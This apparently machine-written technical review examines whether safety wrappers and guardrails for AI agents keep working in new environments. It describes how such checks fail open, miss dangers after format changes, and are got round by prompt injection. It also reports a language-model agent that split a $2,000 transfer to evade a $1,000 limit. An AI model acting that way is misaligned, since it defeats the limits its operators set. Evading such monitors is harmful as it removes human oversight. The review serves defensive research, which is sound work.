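# Whether safety wrappers built for one simulated environment work in others

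## What a safety wrapper is and what can change around it

A safety wrapper is software that sits between an AI agent and its environment. It checks each action the agent proposes and can block or replace it. Engineers use wrappers with game-playing programs, robots and automated vehicles, and more recently with language models that send email or move money for users. A wrapper is normally developed in one environment, often a simulator, and its performance there does not establish how well it will work elsewhere. For example, a rule that keeps a robot off one patch of wet floor may fail to keep it off another, or may stop it on dry ground.

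### The loop, with and without a wrapper

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trying actions and receiving a score. The *environment* is the world the agent acts in, simulated or real. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, which in a video game includes the position of everything that matters on the screen. The agent picks an *action* a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The *dynamics* determine how the environment moves from one state to the next. They usually involve chance, so they are normally written P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s. The agent's *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability that it picks a in s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of rewards, with later rewards counting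 for less. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes this setup under its usual name, a Markov decision process.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent learning by trial and error without prior knowledge has to try a disastrous action, or one much like it, before learning to avoid it. The paper focuses on catastrophes, which are outcomes the designers declare unacceptable however much reward they bring.

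At each step, the agent proposes an action a in state s. The wrapper reads a and all or part of s, depending on the access its designers gave it, and checks whether a is dangerous. It passes a harmless action through unchanged and replaces a dangerous one with a safe action a*. In the version of Saunders and colleagues, the agent also receives a penalty in place of the reward when its action is replaced. The environment responds to the action the wrapper sends, so the agent learns from the environment and wrapper together. Saunders and colleagues remark that frequent replacement in effect changes the game's dynamics.

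Some wrappers act earlier, giving the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses; Pranger and Könighofer provide both kinds. The loop is much the same for a language-model agent, whose actions are mostly tool calls (requests to run another program). In the *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) design, the wrapper receives the agent's plan, the proposed call and its arguments, then allows the call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback. If the agent runs out of retries, the wrapper blocks the call permanently and alerts a human.

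### Four parts, and a toy rule for Pong

Every wrapper has an input, a definition of danger, a prediction of what the proposed action will lead to, and a fallback action to send when it blocks. Control engineers call a wrapper a "safety filter" and divide it slightly differently. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, distinguish a monitor that decides whether a proposed action is safe, an intervention scheme that modifies or overrides it, and a fallback policy that can keep the system safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses the same division. The monitor is too broad a unit for studying transfer because it includes the input, definition and prediction, and a new environment may disrupt only one of them.

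Hsu and colleagues distinguish the failure set, the states a system must never enter, from a safe set, states from which it can avoid failure forever. A drone flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it is already unsafe, even though it hasn't yet entered the failure set. Designers choose what counts as failure, but which states are safe depends on the dynamics, such as how hard the drone can brake, and so varies between environments even when they define a crash the same way.

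All four parts fit into one line of code for Pong, the video game in which each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. Saunders and colleagues declared a strip at the bottom of the screen a "Catastrophe Zone" for the paddle, with "up" as the fallback action. They trained their wrapper on examples, but a hand-written rule shows the parts more clearly. Suppose the strip begins at row 180, counting from the top, and each press of "down" moves the paddle 6 rows (the numbers are invented). The rule would then replace "down" with "up" whenever the paddle is at row 174 or lower on the screen.

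The input is one number, the paddle's row. The danger zone is the strip from row 180 on. The prediction is easy to overlook because it is part of the threshold of 174, which is 180 minus 6, and the 6 comes from this version of Pong. The fallback action is "up".

Small changes to the game can make the rule fail without producing an error message. If the paddle moves twice as fast, the rule allows "down" at row 170 and the paddle lands at row 182, inside the strip. If 20 rows are cropped from the top of the picture, the strip begins at row 160, but the rule still doesn't act until row 174. If the two controls are swapped, the rule checks for the wrong command and replaces it with the wrong one. In ordinary Pong, where the bottom of the screen is harmless, every block is a mistake.

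### Blockers, shields and guardrails

Designers can write the judgement by hand, train it on examples, or compute it from a model of the environment. The names in use only partly match these three methods.

The term "blocker" comes from Saunders and colleagues, who used it for a classifier trained to imitate a human overseer. Here it covers any wrapper based on a yes-or-no judgement of each action, including hand-written ones. A shield is a wrapper that a program computes from an explicit model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield as a wrapper around "compatible environments". Compatibility matters because, according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier shields work only if their builders already know the dynamics that affect safety.

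Safety wrappers for language-model agents are called guardrails. The examples in *guardscope* (2026) range from Llama Guard, a model that classifies input and output text, to GuardAgent, which turns a safety request into code that checks the agent's actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) divides guardrails into neural ones, which use a second language model as a judge, and symbolic ones, which apply explicit rules. Many systems mix the two by having a language model write the rules.

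Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, distinguishes shields from guardrails by what each has to decide. A shield assumes that a program can check the safety requirement exactly. For example, a program can enforce an email-and-payments assistant's daily cap on transfers to one person by keeping a running total. But whether an email contains personal information depends on its meaning, and only a fallible judge can decide that.

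Writers still use these terms loosely. ShieldAgent, which checks the actions of language-model agents against rules drawn from policy documents, is a guardrail in this vocabulary despite its name, and Ray counts his own gate for tool calls as a descendant of shields. Programmers also use "wrapper" in a narrower sense. Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface for reinforcement-learning environments, lets a user put a layer of code around an environment, and Pranger and Könighofer deliver their shields in that form. A shared interface makes a wrapper easy to attach to a second environment, but it doesn't affect whether the wrapper's judgements are right there.

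### What may change

"A new environment" can mean many things, and some changes replace only the agent. The table gives a Pong example of each kind of change and names the parts of the toy rule, or of a more elaborate wrapper, that the change strains most.

| Change | In Pong | Parts under strain |
|---|---|---|
| New agent | Another program moves the paddle and visits positions the old one avoided | Any part that designers tuned on the old agent's behaviour |
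| New layout | The forbidden strip moves to the top of the screen | Definition of danger, fallback action |
| New task | Points come from long rallies instead of winning | Threshold: the same blocks may now cost more |
| New dynamics | The paddle moves 12 rows per press, or coasts | Prediction |
| New hazards | Touching the ball becomes a catastrophe | Definition of danger, and probably the input |
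| New interface | The picture changes size, or a dial replaces "up" and "down" | Input, fallback action |
| New simulator | Another team rewrites Pong with its own colours and timing | Input, prediction |
| Real world | A motor drives a physical paddle and a camera watches it | All four |

Success under one of these changes is weak evidence of success under the others. Saunders and colleagues tested their Pong Blocker on several new agents, including one they trained to seek out the forbidden strip, and it stopped every catastrophe. This is good evidence that the Blocker works with new agents in Pong, but the screen, strip and paddle never changed, so the trials didn't test a new layout or new dynamics. Even the evidence about agents is limited, because an agent changes as it learns and keeps reaching states that are new to the wrapper.

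Moving a wrapper from a simulator to the real world raises problems of its own. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) contrasts closed environments, where designers can specify every scenario in advance, with open ones, where they cannot. Most simulators are closed in this sense, while roads are open. Hardware also adds requirements that a simulator can hide. *Physical AI* (2026) lists control deadlines, fresh estimates of the state, corrective actions the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the wrapper's own calculation fails. Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down while a human did the blocking, which is not possible in traffic.

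### The wrapper, the method and the guarantee

Transfer means keeping a stated level of safety and usefulness in an environment the wrapper was not built or tuned for. A claim that "the approach transfers" may refer to the finished wrapper (the same code, weights and thresholds), the method of building one, or the guarantee (the proof or statistical bound) that came with the original.

Pranger and Könighofer's tool follows the same steps each time, but every environment needs its own model and gets its own shield. Outside the grid worlds for which the tool generates models automatically, the user must usually also write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. Pranger and Könighofer say that the modelling can take considerable effort. By contrast, Saunders and colleagues' finished Pong Blocker also worked with new agents, but they judged that their method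 would take too much human labour in other games. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe would be walking off a ledge, they estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will avoid a specified class of failures, and doesn't mean the system is absolutely safe. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain, which for a car might include the weather, the type of road and the time of day. The core condition for a safety filter, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, is that the system starts in a region where the fallback policy can keep it safe and the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor's test.

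Suppose someone computes a shield for a floor where a robot slips one time in ten, then installs it on a floor where the robot slips three times in ten. The software still runs, and it may keep the robot safe if the designers left enough margin, but the safety proof applies only to the first floor. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that learns a model of unknown dynamics, including error margins, and uses it to compute a new shield that is safe in the true environment with high confidence. The method and the form of its guarantee can carry over to another environment, but the shield has to be recomputed.

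### Missed dangers, needless blocks and task success

A wrapper can err by letting a dangerous action through, which is a missed danger, or by stopping a harmless one, which is a needless block. Ray defines the two rates with separate denominators:

- missed-danger rate β = P(wrapper passes the action | the action is dangerous)
- needless-block rate α = P(wrapper blocks the action | the action is harmless)

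The separate denominators matter because dangerous actions are often rare. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous and a wrapper allows all 1,000, it is right 99% of the time, but its missed-danger rate is 100%.

Small rates also add up over a long task. If a share q of proposals is dangerous, the wrapper misses a share β of those, and the steps are independent, Ray's formula for the chance of at least one missed danger in H steps is 1 − (1 − qβ)^H. With q = 1% and β = 5%, the chance is about 5% over 100 steps and about 39% over 1,000. The same wrapper is therefore more likely to miss a danger in an environment with longer tasks.

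Neither the rate of needless blocks nor the rate of missed dangers is enough on its own to judge a wrapper. A wrapper that blocks nothing has no needless blocks and doesn't affect task success, but it misses every danger. One that blocks everything completes no tasks, yet it never misses a danger, at least where refusing to act is itself safe. That is usually true when the action is sending an email, but not when it is controlling a moving car. Hsu and colleagues note that never turning a robot on would keep it from catastrophic failure.

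Even a reasonable calibration procedure can end up blocking everything. When Ray calibrated 23 language-model judges to miss at most 5% of dangerous requests, every judge's threshold blocked all requests. He had only 35 dangerous examples, and small samples make this kind of calibration more cautious. With a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the dangerous requests and blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

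Task success should be reported separately, because the two error rates don't measure what the agent does after a block. Sah (2026) tested language-model agents on simulated airline and retail customer service in *The Verifier Tax*. The wrapper intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both successfully and safely. After a block, they recovered in 21% of cases at best, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of tasks completed correctly and without a violation as the main measure of such wrappers, but warns that Sah's finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

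Task success alone is also a misleading measure. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training. Ray tested a tool-using agent in 949 runs per condition and found that his stricter gate cut the success rate of planted malicious instructions from 4.7% to 0.4%. The gate also stopped 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

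## What the wrapper can read

A wrapper judges actions using the kinds of data its original environment supplied, such as pixel coordinates, a simulator's named variables, the name and arguments of a tool call, or a log in a particular layout. A new environment may present the same danger in a different form. The wrapper then applies a sound rule to the wrong data, often without an error message.

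### One rule after a change of service

In an invented example, an assistant can send money, and a rule blocks any payment above $500. The code checks whether the tool's name is `send_payment` and whether the field `amount` is greater than 500. If the field is missing, the code treats the amount as zero, a common programming shortcut. The table shows what can happen when the assistant moves to another payment service.

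| Change in the new service | What the rule finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's name is `transfer_funds` | A tool it has no rule for | A $2,000 payment passes |
| The field's name is `value` | No `amount`, so zero | A $2,000 payment passes |
| Amounts are in cents | 2,000 for a $20 payment | The rule stops a harmless payment |
| Amounts arrive as text | Text that it cannot compare with a number | The program reports an error |

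Only the last change is easy to notice. A change of unit in the other direction, from cents to dollars, is more dangerous. A rule with a limit of 50,000 cents ($500) lets a $2,000 payment through when the new service reports it as 2,000.

Knocking a camera out of position causes the same problem as cropping the picture in Pong. Suppose a robot's wrapper treats pixel columns 300 to 420 as the wet patch of floor, but the patch now appears at columns 240 to 360. The wrapper lets the robot onto the left half of the patch and keeps it off a dry strip to its right.

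Simulators also supply information that no real sensor does. A simulated drone can read its exact distance from a wall. A real drone's estimate might be off by 0.2 metres and a tenth of a second old, and at 3 metres per second that delay adds another 0.3 metres of error. A wrapper set to step in at a measured distance of 1 metre may then act when the true distance is only 0.5 metres. Designers can widen the margin to allow for such errors, but the wrapper will then block more actions that were safe. Variables such as the slipperiness of the floor are harder to handle, because the simulator stores them as numbers and a real robot has to infer them.

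Language-model agents have no standard log either. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a collection of agent records to OpenClaw, whose agents work across tools, sessions and outside services, and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some releases of the OpenClaw data store the relevant facts in structured fields. Others leave them in nested transcripts, so a program may have to work out from the conversation whether an action needed approval. Moving to a new product also introduces hazards that the old rules don't list, which is a separate problem from reading the log.

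### Failing open and failing closed

A wrapper that cannot read its input *fails open* if it allows the action and *fails closed* if it blocks the action. In the payment example, the wrapper fails open because the programmer chose zero as the default for a missing `amount`. It would have failed closed if the programmer had chosen to block any call without an `amount`.

Failing closed makes a failure easier to notice, because payments stop and people complain, whereas a wrapper that fails open looks like one that has found nothing wrong. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a guardrail for tool calls, recommends failing safe when the language model used as a judge is unavailable. For an email or a payment, failing safe normally means failing closed, but a moving car still needs a safe fallback action.

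Neither setting helps when wrong input looks normal. A program can detect a missing field, but an amount in the wrong unit or a shifted picture is still valid input. Catching these errors requires a separate check against a known value, such as the size of a particular payment or the position of a marker on the floor.

Failing closed can also distort a safety test. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents a guardrail that checks an agent's tool calls step by step. Its implementation requires the agent to write each call as plain text after the labels "Action:" and "Action Input:", and runs a tool only if a parser finds them. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which proposes a rival framework, reports that GPT-5.1 often failed to follow this format. The model tends to use its own built-in way of calling functions, and it often produced arguments without a function name, or an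 ordinary sentence. The parser ignored both, so most tool calls never ran and the agent gave up after a few rounds. The tools and tasks were unchanged, so switching the agent was enough to cause the failure. The paper leaves ToolSafe's results for GPT-5.1 blank because the scores would have measured a broken pipeline. An agent that runs no tools carries out few attacks, so a less careful comparison could have recorded this as excellent protection.

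Guardrails also differ in their outputs. To compare them, *RePolicy* (2026) had to use each one's native layout and translate its answers into "safe" or "unsafe". One family of labels includes "Controversial", which *RePolicy* counts as unsafe. An engineer who connects such a guardrail to a new agent also has to decide how to count "Controversial", and counting it as safe would make the wrapper fail open on uncertain cases.

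### Chat guardrails and agent records

Most of the widely used guardrails were trained on chat examples, each consisting of a user's prompt, an assistant's reply and a label. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG*, tested them on complete agent records, which include the tool calls and what the tools returned. A record counts as unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. In one test set, an early version of the ATBench benchmark, 250 of the 500 records were unsafe. Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's chat guardrail, flagged 17 of the unsafe records and none of the safe ones.

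Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch in training data, because these guardrails were trained on single prompts and short dialogues rather than long records full of tool calls. Under their standard instructions, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, a similar model from Alibaba's Qwen team, also judge only the last message. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list has three people with that name, and the agent guesses that the user means a coworker and sends the money. The last message reports that the transfer succeeded and contains nothing that looks dangerous.

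Record length is another obstacle. ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail, can read only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at once, so Liu and colleagues split the records into single exchanges for it. They based the final verdict only on the exchanges between user and agent. The larger of ShieldGemma's two versions caught 2.8% of the unsafe records.

The training explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't isolate it. They gave general-purpose models AgentDoG's instructions, which ask about every action in the record, and gave most guardrails their native instructions, so some of the gap may come from the instructions rather than the training. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that a simple linear measurement of the guardrails' internal states could correctly order most pairs of safe and unsafe tool use, even where the guardrails' verdicts were poor.

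Chat guardrails also do better when the task resembles their training. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports a test in which guardrails checked only the agent's final reply before delivery. Without a guardrail, 33 of 35 replies were unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG 1.5 cut the unsafe share to 43%, and Llama Guard 3 8B did nearly as well. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that Llama Guard's trouble comes from the long record.

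### Specialists outside their own format

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares guardrails on three benchmarks with different inputs. The first is a later version of ATBench with 1,000 agent records. PolicyGuardBench pairs an agent record with a written policy, and the guardrail has to detect whether the agent broke that policy. DynaBench also supplies a policy, which can change from one example to the next.

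The score is F1, which combines two percentages. *Precision* is the share of flagged records that really are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe records that the guardrail flags, so recall is 100% minus the missed-danger rate. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and a low value of either pulls the score down. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) give Llama Guard 3 8B a precision of 85.7% and a recall of 3.8% on the 1,000 records, which makes an F1 of 7.3.

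| Guardrail | Main purpose | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 7.30 | 59.53 | 13.19 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Chat | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent records | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Several formats | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 66.52 | 81.79 | 76.90 |

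PolicyGuard-4B has the steepest fall, from 87.59 to 7.05. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which introduced the model, claims that it generalises across domains, and its 72.00 on DynaBench suggests that it can handle unfamiliar policies. But ATBench supplies no policy, so both the log format and the question differ, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes to the fall. AgentDoG-4B falls less, from 71.10 on ATBench to 60.64 on PolicyGuardBench.

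AgentDoG also has an advantage on ATBench because the same laboratory built both with the same data pipeline, although it kept the test tools separate from the training tools. Even so, AgentDoG-4B's F1 fell from 93.0 on the 500-record version to 71.1 on the later one. Based on the published precision and recall, I calculate that its missed-danger rate rose from about 4% to 11% and its needless-block rate from about 10% to 61%. The later records are more than twice as long on average and use more tools. They are also harder in general, since GPT-5.2 fell from 90.7 to 71.8 in the same tests.

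### Training on the same case in several forms

Pham and colleagues' remedy is to show a guardrail the same kind of danger in many formats. An attempt to leak protected data, for example, can appear as a user's request, as a tool call deep in an agent's log, or as a disclosure by one agent in a team. They took 1,000 cases from public chat-safety datasets and rendered each in up to five forms, or "views": a prompt, a response, a conversation, the log of one agent, and the log of several agents working together. Prompts and responses came from the original data, and a language model wrote the rest. The set has 8,482 samples, about 70% of them agent logs.

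Views of the "same safety case" can describe different events, even when training treats them as a match. The instructions tell the language model to write a new case and to keep features such as the type of failure and the difficulty. One source example is a harmless answer about giving a good presentation at work. In its single-agent view, a user asks for help deleting old presentation files and the agent deletes all of them, which is labeled "unsafe". Training doesn't treat this pair as a match, because matches must also have the same label.

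Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small chat guardrail, on these views. The model turns each view into a vector, a list of numbers, and a classifier converts the vector into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". Training reduces the sum of three penalties, or losses.

The classification loss is −log p(correct label), which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. It trains the model to classify each view separately, but not to treat two formats alike.

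The contrastive loss does that. It takes a view i and a partner p from the same case with the same label, and computes

−log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

Here z is a view's vector after a further transformation that makes all vectors the same length, so the product zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar two views are. The constant τ is 0.07, and the sum runs over the partners and the other views available for comparison in the training batch. The loss is small when the partners are closer to each other than to views of other cases or views with another label. Training therefore moves the vectors of a prompt and a matching agent log closer together, which makes them depend less on format.

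The calibration loss penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence. Let c be the probability the model gives to its own verdict on one view, and r the average probability it gives to the correct label across the matching views. If c exceeds r by more than 0.05, the loss is 0.2 × (c − r − 0.05)². If r exceeds c by more than 0.05, the loss is 0.1 × (r − c − 0.05)². A model that is 95% confident about one view and averages 60% on the matching views incurs a loss of 0.018, and an equal gap in the other direction incurs half that. Pham and colleagues chose unequal weights because a person can review an underconfident verdict, while an overconfident one may let harm through.

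### What the training changed

UniGuard-0.6B gained 45 F1 points on average over the model it started from, and lost only 0.35 on ordinary prompt and response tests. Without the contrastive loss, its score fell from 66.40 to 42.58 on ATBench and from 64.78 to 37.61 on PolicyGuardBench. Removing both the contrastive and the calibration loss lowered the scores less than removing the contrastive loss alone, so the two interact, though the experiment doesn't show how. Leaving out the single-agent logs lowered the score by about four points on each benchmark. Larger models barely helped, with an 8-billion-parameter version scoring 66.82 on ATBench.

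UniGuard's F1 of 66.40 on ATBench doesn't on its own show how well it tells safe records from unsafe ones, or how many harmless actions it would block, and Pham and colleagues don't report its precision and recall. The benchmark has 503 safe and 497 unsafe records, so a program that calls every record unsafe has a precision of 49.7%, a recall of 100% and the same F1 as UniGuard to two decimals. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything and was right 49.6% of the time, but still had an F1 of 66.3.

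The calibration results are clearer. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. Every public guardrail in the comparison had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of the three benchmarks. UniGuard's ECE was 7.93 on ATBench, 9.95 on PolicyGuardBench and 5.94 on DynaBench, against 49.20, 41.35 and 39.50 for its starting model. When UniGuard was trained without the calibration loss, F1 hardly changed but ECE rose to between 25 and 38 points.

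This matters for a wrapper that acts on confident verdicts and sends the rest to a person. Pham and colleagues used their own data to set a confidence threshold at which the guardrail would decide at least 80% of cases itself. On the three benchmarks, whose formats were unfamiliar to the model, the calibrated version still decided 73% to 78%. The uncalibrated version decided only 34% to 42%, leaving most cases to a person. On ATBench, the uncalibrated version was more accurate on the cases it decided, with an F1 of 87.54 against 74.95, but it decided fewer than half as many.

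Pham and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and a language model wrote most of their training data. They claim transfer across the interfaces they studied, but explicitly not to new safety domains, tools or policies. ATBench's records are also synthetic, so a good score on it is weak evidence of performance on a deployed agent's logs, where tools return unplanned errors and partial results.

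## Hand-written rules for what counts as dangerous

A wrapper that reads its input correctly still needs a definition of danger. No program can check "do no harm" directly, so the designer substitutes a condition the wrapper can check, such as "the payment is $1,000 or less". A good condition separates harmful actions from harmless ones in the environment the designer had in mind, but in other environments it may pick out the wrong actions or none at all.

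### From an aim to a condition

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that an agent cannot act on a norm such as "prevent fires" until someone maps it to what that agent can do. The paper's fire rule applies when a flammable object is next to a heat source, and it requires the agent to separate the two before finishing its task. In a kitchen, these might be a tea towel and a hob. Software labels the objects in the scene as "flammable" or "heat source".

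The rule treats an object labelled flammable as likely to catch fire when it is next to a heat source. In a workshop, it misses a rag several metres from a grinder, even though sparks can reach that far. In a restaurant kitchen, where oil sits over a flame all day, it flags ordinary cooking. It also never flags a can of solvent that nobody labelled flammable.

A designer adjusts the rule until it rarely misses a dangerous action or blocks a safe one in the first environment. A new environment changes which actions are dangerous, but the rule stays the same. Blockers that learn from human decisions have the same problem because they also rely on a proxy for danger, although nobody writes it down.

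### A limit on bank transfers

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank in which no single transfer may exceed $1,000. A separate policy forbids "structuring", which means splitting a payment to get under the limit. The bank needs this second policy because split payments would obey the limit but defeat its purpose.

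In one example from Yu and colleagues, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000 and described it as an internal correction. A language model without tools refused and cited the limit. When the model had a transfer tool and the bank recorded violations without stopping them, the model sent two transfers of $1,000. Yu and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't report how often agents split payments. They tested only this one kind of task.

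A blocker that checks only whether `amount > 1000` would let both transfers through, along with any number of others of $1,000 or less. The obvious fix is to track T, the total the agent has already sent to the same recipient that day, and block a payment of x dollars if x + T > 1000. This stops the second transfer, but the agent can still split the money across two days or two recipients. It also stops a tenant from paying a landlord $700 in rent and a $400 deposit on the same day. Every fix adds an assumption about how this bank's customers normally pay.

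The number has even less meaning outside the bank, as these invented cases show.

| Environment | Effect of the $1,000 limit | A possible stand-in for the same aim |
|---|---|---|
| Personal bank account | Stops large single payments, misses split ones | A running total for each recipient |
| Company account | Stops most ordinary supplier invoices | Approval for payments to new suppliers |
| File system | None, because deleting a file has no amount | Approval for deletions outside the project folder |
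| Kitchen robot | None, because turning on a hob has no amount | No heating of an empty pan |

In all four environments, the aim is roughly that the agent shouldn't cause a serious loss without permission. A program can't check that directly, so it has to be translated into specific conditions, which have almost nothing in common across the environments.

### AgentSpec rules for code, robots and cars

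Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer a small programming language for writing such rules. Each rule has a *trigger* (the event that makes the software evaluate the rule), a *check* (one or more conditions, all of which must hold) and an *enforcement* (what the software does if they hold). The same form works in three very different domains:

| | Code-writing agent | Household robot | Automated car |
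|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to run a Python program | The robot is about to pour | The driving situation changes |
| Check | The program contacts a website off the approved list and writes out content | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet | The vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres |
| Enforcement | Ask the user | Stop | Reset the distances for following, yielding, overtaking and stopping |

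The code rule uses two conditions to approximate "spreads harmful web content". The software looks for them in the program's source text and doesn't trace where the data goes. Wang and colleagues consider this a sufficient first safeguard and say that tracing the data would make it more accurate. If an agent saves a page with one program and prints it with another, each program might satisfy only one condition, like the payments of the customer who splits a payment.

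The pouring rule stops a robot from emptying a mug of water onto a laptop but lets it water a houseplant. On its own, it prevented 96 risky cases in SafeAgentBench, a collection of household tasks. But the rule checks only the target, so its success depends on which objects and liquids the household contains. In a home with a dog, the robot couldn't fill the water bowl until someone added the bowl to the list of allowed targets. And if the robot were holding bleach, the rule would still let it pour the bleach onto the houseplant.

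The driving rule uses 10 metres as a proxy for "too close to stop safely". Ignoring reaction time, a car's stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b its deceleration. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), a car that can decelerate at 7 m/s² needs about 5 metres to stop. If ice reduces its deceleration to 1 m/s², it needs about 35 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat, dry pavement and concludes that a single worst-case distance for all roads would probably produce a car that people don't want to use.

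The hand-written rules worked well in the environments they were written for. With AgentSpec in place, the household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed traffic laws in every run of eight scenarios.

The results for code are more mixed. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote rules for 25 categories of risky code and had the agent attempt 30 tasks in each. The category counts add up to 333 programs that broke a rule. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 harmless, including all 24 that the rule on "unsafe deserialization" flagged. Deserialization turns stored data back into live objects, which can run hostile code if the data comes from an untrusted source. These 24 programs used data that the agent had written itself, so they matched the rule without posing that danger.

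AgentSpec transfers easily because its language and three-part form don't depend on the domain. For each new domain, a developer supplies the parts that define danger, which are new code for the conditions and, where necessary, new enforcement actions. Wang and colleagues test how general the rules are by counting the cases each rule covers and trying rules on unseen cases from the same datasets, but they don't try a rule in another environment.

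### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun also used OpenAI's o1 model to write them. They gave the model a description of the agent and its tools, and three sample rules. For code and robots, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest.

The model's rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some of the misses came from rules that followed the examples too closely (overfitting). For instance, a rule against deleting critical configuration files covered only the files and folders named in the examples. It left similar files in the same system directory unprotected, even though the environment hadn't changed.

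For the household robot, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for the rules, so they missed about 29% of the risky cases. (Elsewhere it describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which doesn't fit that recall.) The rules also blocked too much when the instruction was vague. For example, o1 turned a guideline against pouring liquids unsafely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

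In driving, the model's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Two of the three failures involved traffic lights. In the third, the law required cars to stay below 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the model's rule applied the limit only to the fast lane.

One of the successful rules, which o1 wrote to prevent collisions, stops the car suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres. That was enough in the test scenarios, but cars in a queue or a car park are often within five metres of something. At 50 km/h the rule brakes too late, because the car needs about 14 metres to stop even on a dry road with the braking assumed above. The hand-written version adjusts the car's distances so that it can slow down, follow or overtake smoothly.

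Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in the company preprint *NOMOS*, found a different kind of error when a language model turned customer-service policies into rules for tool calls. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools the agent needed for authentication, so the agent could never satisfy the rule. Another rule would have required the user's approval just to look up a flight's status.

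NOMOS checks each proposed rule against the descriptions of the available tools, and in doing so repaired or rejected 37% of the rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. This check can detect a rule that cannot work, but it can't establish that a working rule protects what the policy's author cared about.

Its banking rule allows payments only to people named by the user or listed in the account's transaction history. Checking the recipient is a better stand-in for danger than a dollar limit. Yu, Kim and Choi tested the rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, where attackers hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads (prompt injection). The rule blocked every payment to the attacker's account in 288 attack cases. In eight cases, however, the agent made the attacker's payment to someone already in the history,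 which the rule allowed. The rule also blocked a bill payment that the user had requested, because the account number appeared only on the bill.

### Moving a rule unchanged

Direct tests of a hand-written rule in a second environment are rare, and there appear to be no published tests that move an unchanged blocker from one driving or robotics simulator to another. The closest evidence concerns tool-using agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, wrote AgentSpec rules for each of AgentDojo's four suites of tasks and applied each rule to all four.

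A rule blocked actions that changed something, such as sending a message, if the recipient or other target was not on an approved list. The researchers built these lists partly from the agent's behaviour in runs without attacks, so the rules are not purely hand-written. The table shows the share of injected instructions whose resulting action triggered the rule.

| Rule written for | Used on office tasks | Used on banking | Used on Slack | Used on travel |
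|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 6% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Banking | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slack | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Travel | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

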